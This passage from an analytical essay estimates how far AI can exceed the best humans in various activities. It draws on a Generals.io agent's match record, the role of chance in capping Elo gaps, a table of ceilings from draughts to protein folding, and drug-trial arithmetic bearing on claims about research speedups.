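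The agent won 946 of its 1,147 rated games, or 82.5 percent, and was first in all ten weekly rankings. It beat the player the community regards as the best ever by 189 games to 67, and another top player by 32 to 18. These results correspond to Elo leads of 180 and 100 points, each less than one of the 200-point steps used for chess. The best chess engines are three to six such steps above the human record.

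Chance may explain part of the difference. Generals.io has random maps and hidden armies, so even the best player must sometimes guess. If a coin toss decided two games in every five and the better player won the rest, a perfect player would win 80 percent of games against everyone, and nobody could be more than 241 Elo points ahead of anyone else.

But chance can't be the whole explanation. The agent won all 13 games against the strongest program that doesn't use learning. It also won 22 of 23 against an earlier learning program, and its one loss came from a connection failure. Programs may be easier to predict than people, but these results show that skill can win nearly every game. The agent was also small, with about 15 million parameters, and trained for a week on four graphics processors. The room above the best humans in this game is therefore at least as large as the agent's lead,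 and a larger agent might well extend that lead.

### What sets the ceiling

These contests suggest sorting activities by what limits further gains in performance. The table's last column gives the best available measure of AI's lead over the best humans.

| What sets the ceiling | Example | AI's lead so far |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect play, which ends in a draw | Draughts | Very small against the best player |
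| Perfect play, still far off for humans | Chess | Three or more steps of 200 Elo points |
| Chance and hidden information | Generals.io | About half a step to one step |
| What anyone can know about the future | Forecasting elections | None measurable |
| How far people will change their minds | Text persuasion | 4 to 6 points of agreement |
| The time that physical processes take | Drug trials | No direct measure |
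| Speed and memory | Arithmetic | Decades of human work in under a second |
| The difficulty of finding an answer that is easy to check | Protein shapes, proofs | Far ahead on protein shapes |

The activities in the last two rows have the most room above the best human. In a search for a proof or a protein shape, the answer doesn't depend on luck or on anyone's opinion, and there are far more possibilities than a person could examine. Machines can try many of them and learn from the results. But intelligence doesn't help in every search. If someone picks the code for a lock at random, a genius needs as many guesses on average as anyone else, and a machine that tries a million codes a second opens the lock sooner only because it is faster.

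The room above the best human can also change. People can use AI themselves, which raises the level of the best human, and better data reduces a forecaster's irreducible error. AI's lead in persuasion depends on the medium, since the same AI was well ahead of the debaters at full speed but no better than them at their speed.

Many jobs have several of these ceilings at once. In drug development, for example, suppose one candidate drug in ten works and each trial takes three years. Someone choosing at random would need ten trials on average to find a drug that works, and a perfect judge would need one, so better judgement can improve the success rate at most tenfold. Each trial would still take three years. For a company that can afford only one trial at a time, perfect judgement would cut the average wait from 30 years to three. For a company that can afford to test all ten drugs at once,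 it would save money but no time.

By the same reasoning, Kokotajlo and Lifland's 1,000-fold headroom in research taste implies that today's best researchers get at most a thousandth of the progress they could get from the same computing power. That is possible if small experiments could replace most of the large ones, but much less likely if most of the computing power goes to experiments that even an ideal researcher would have to run.
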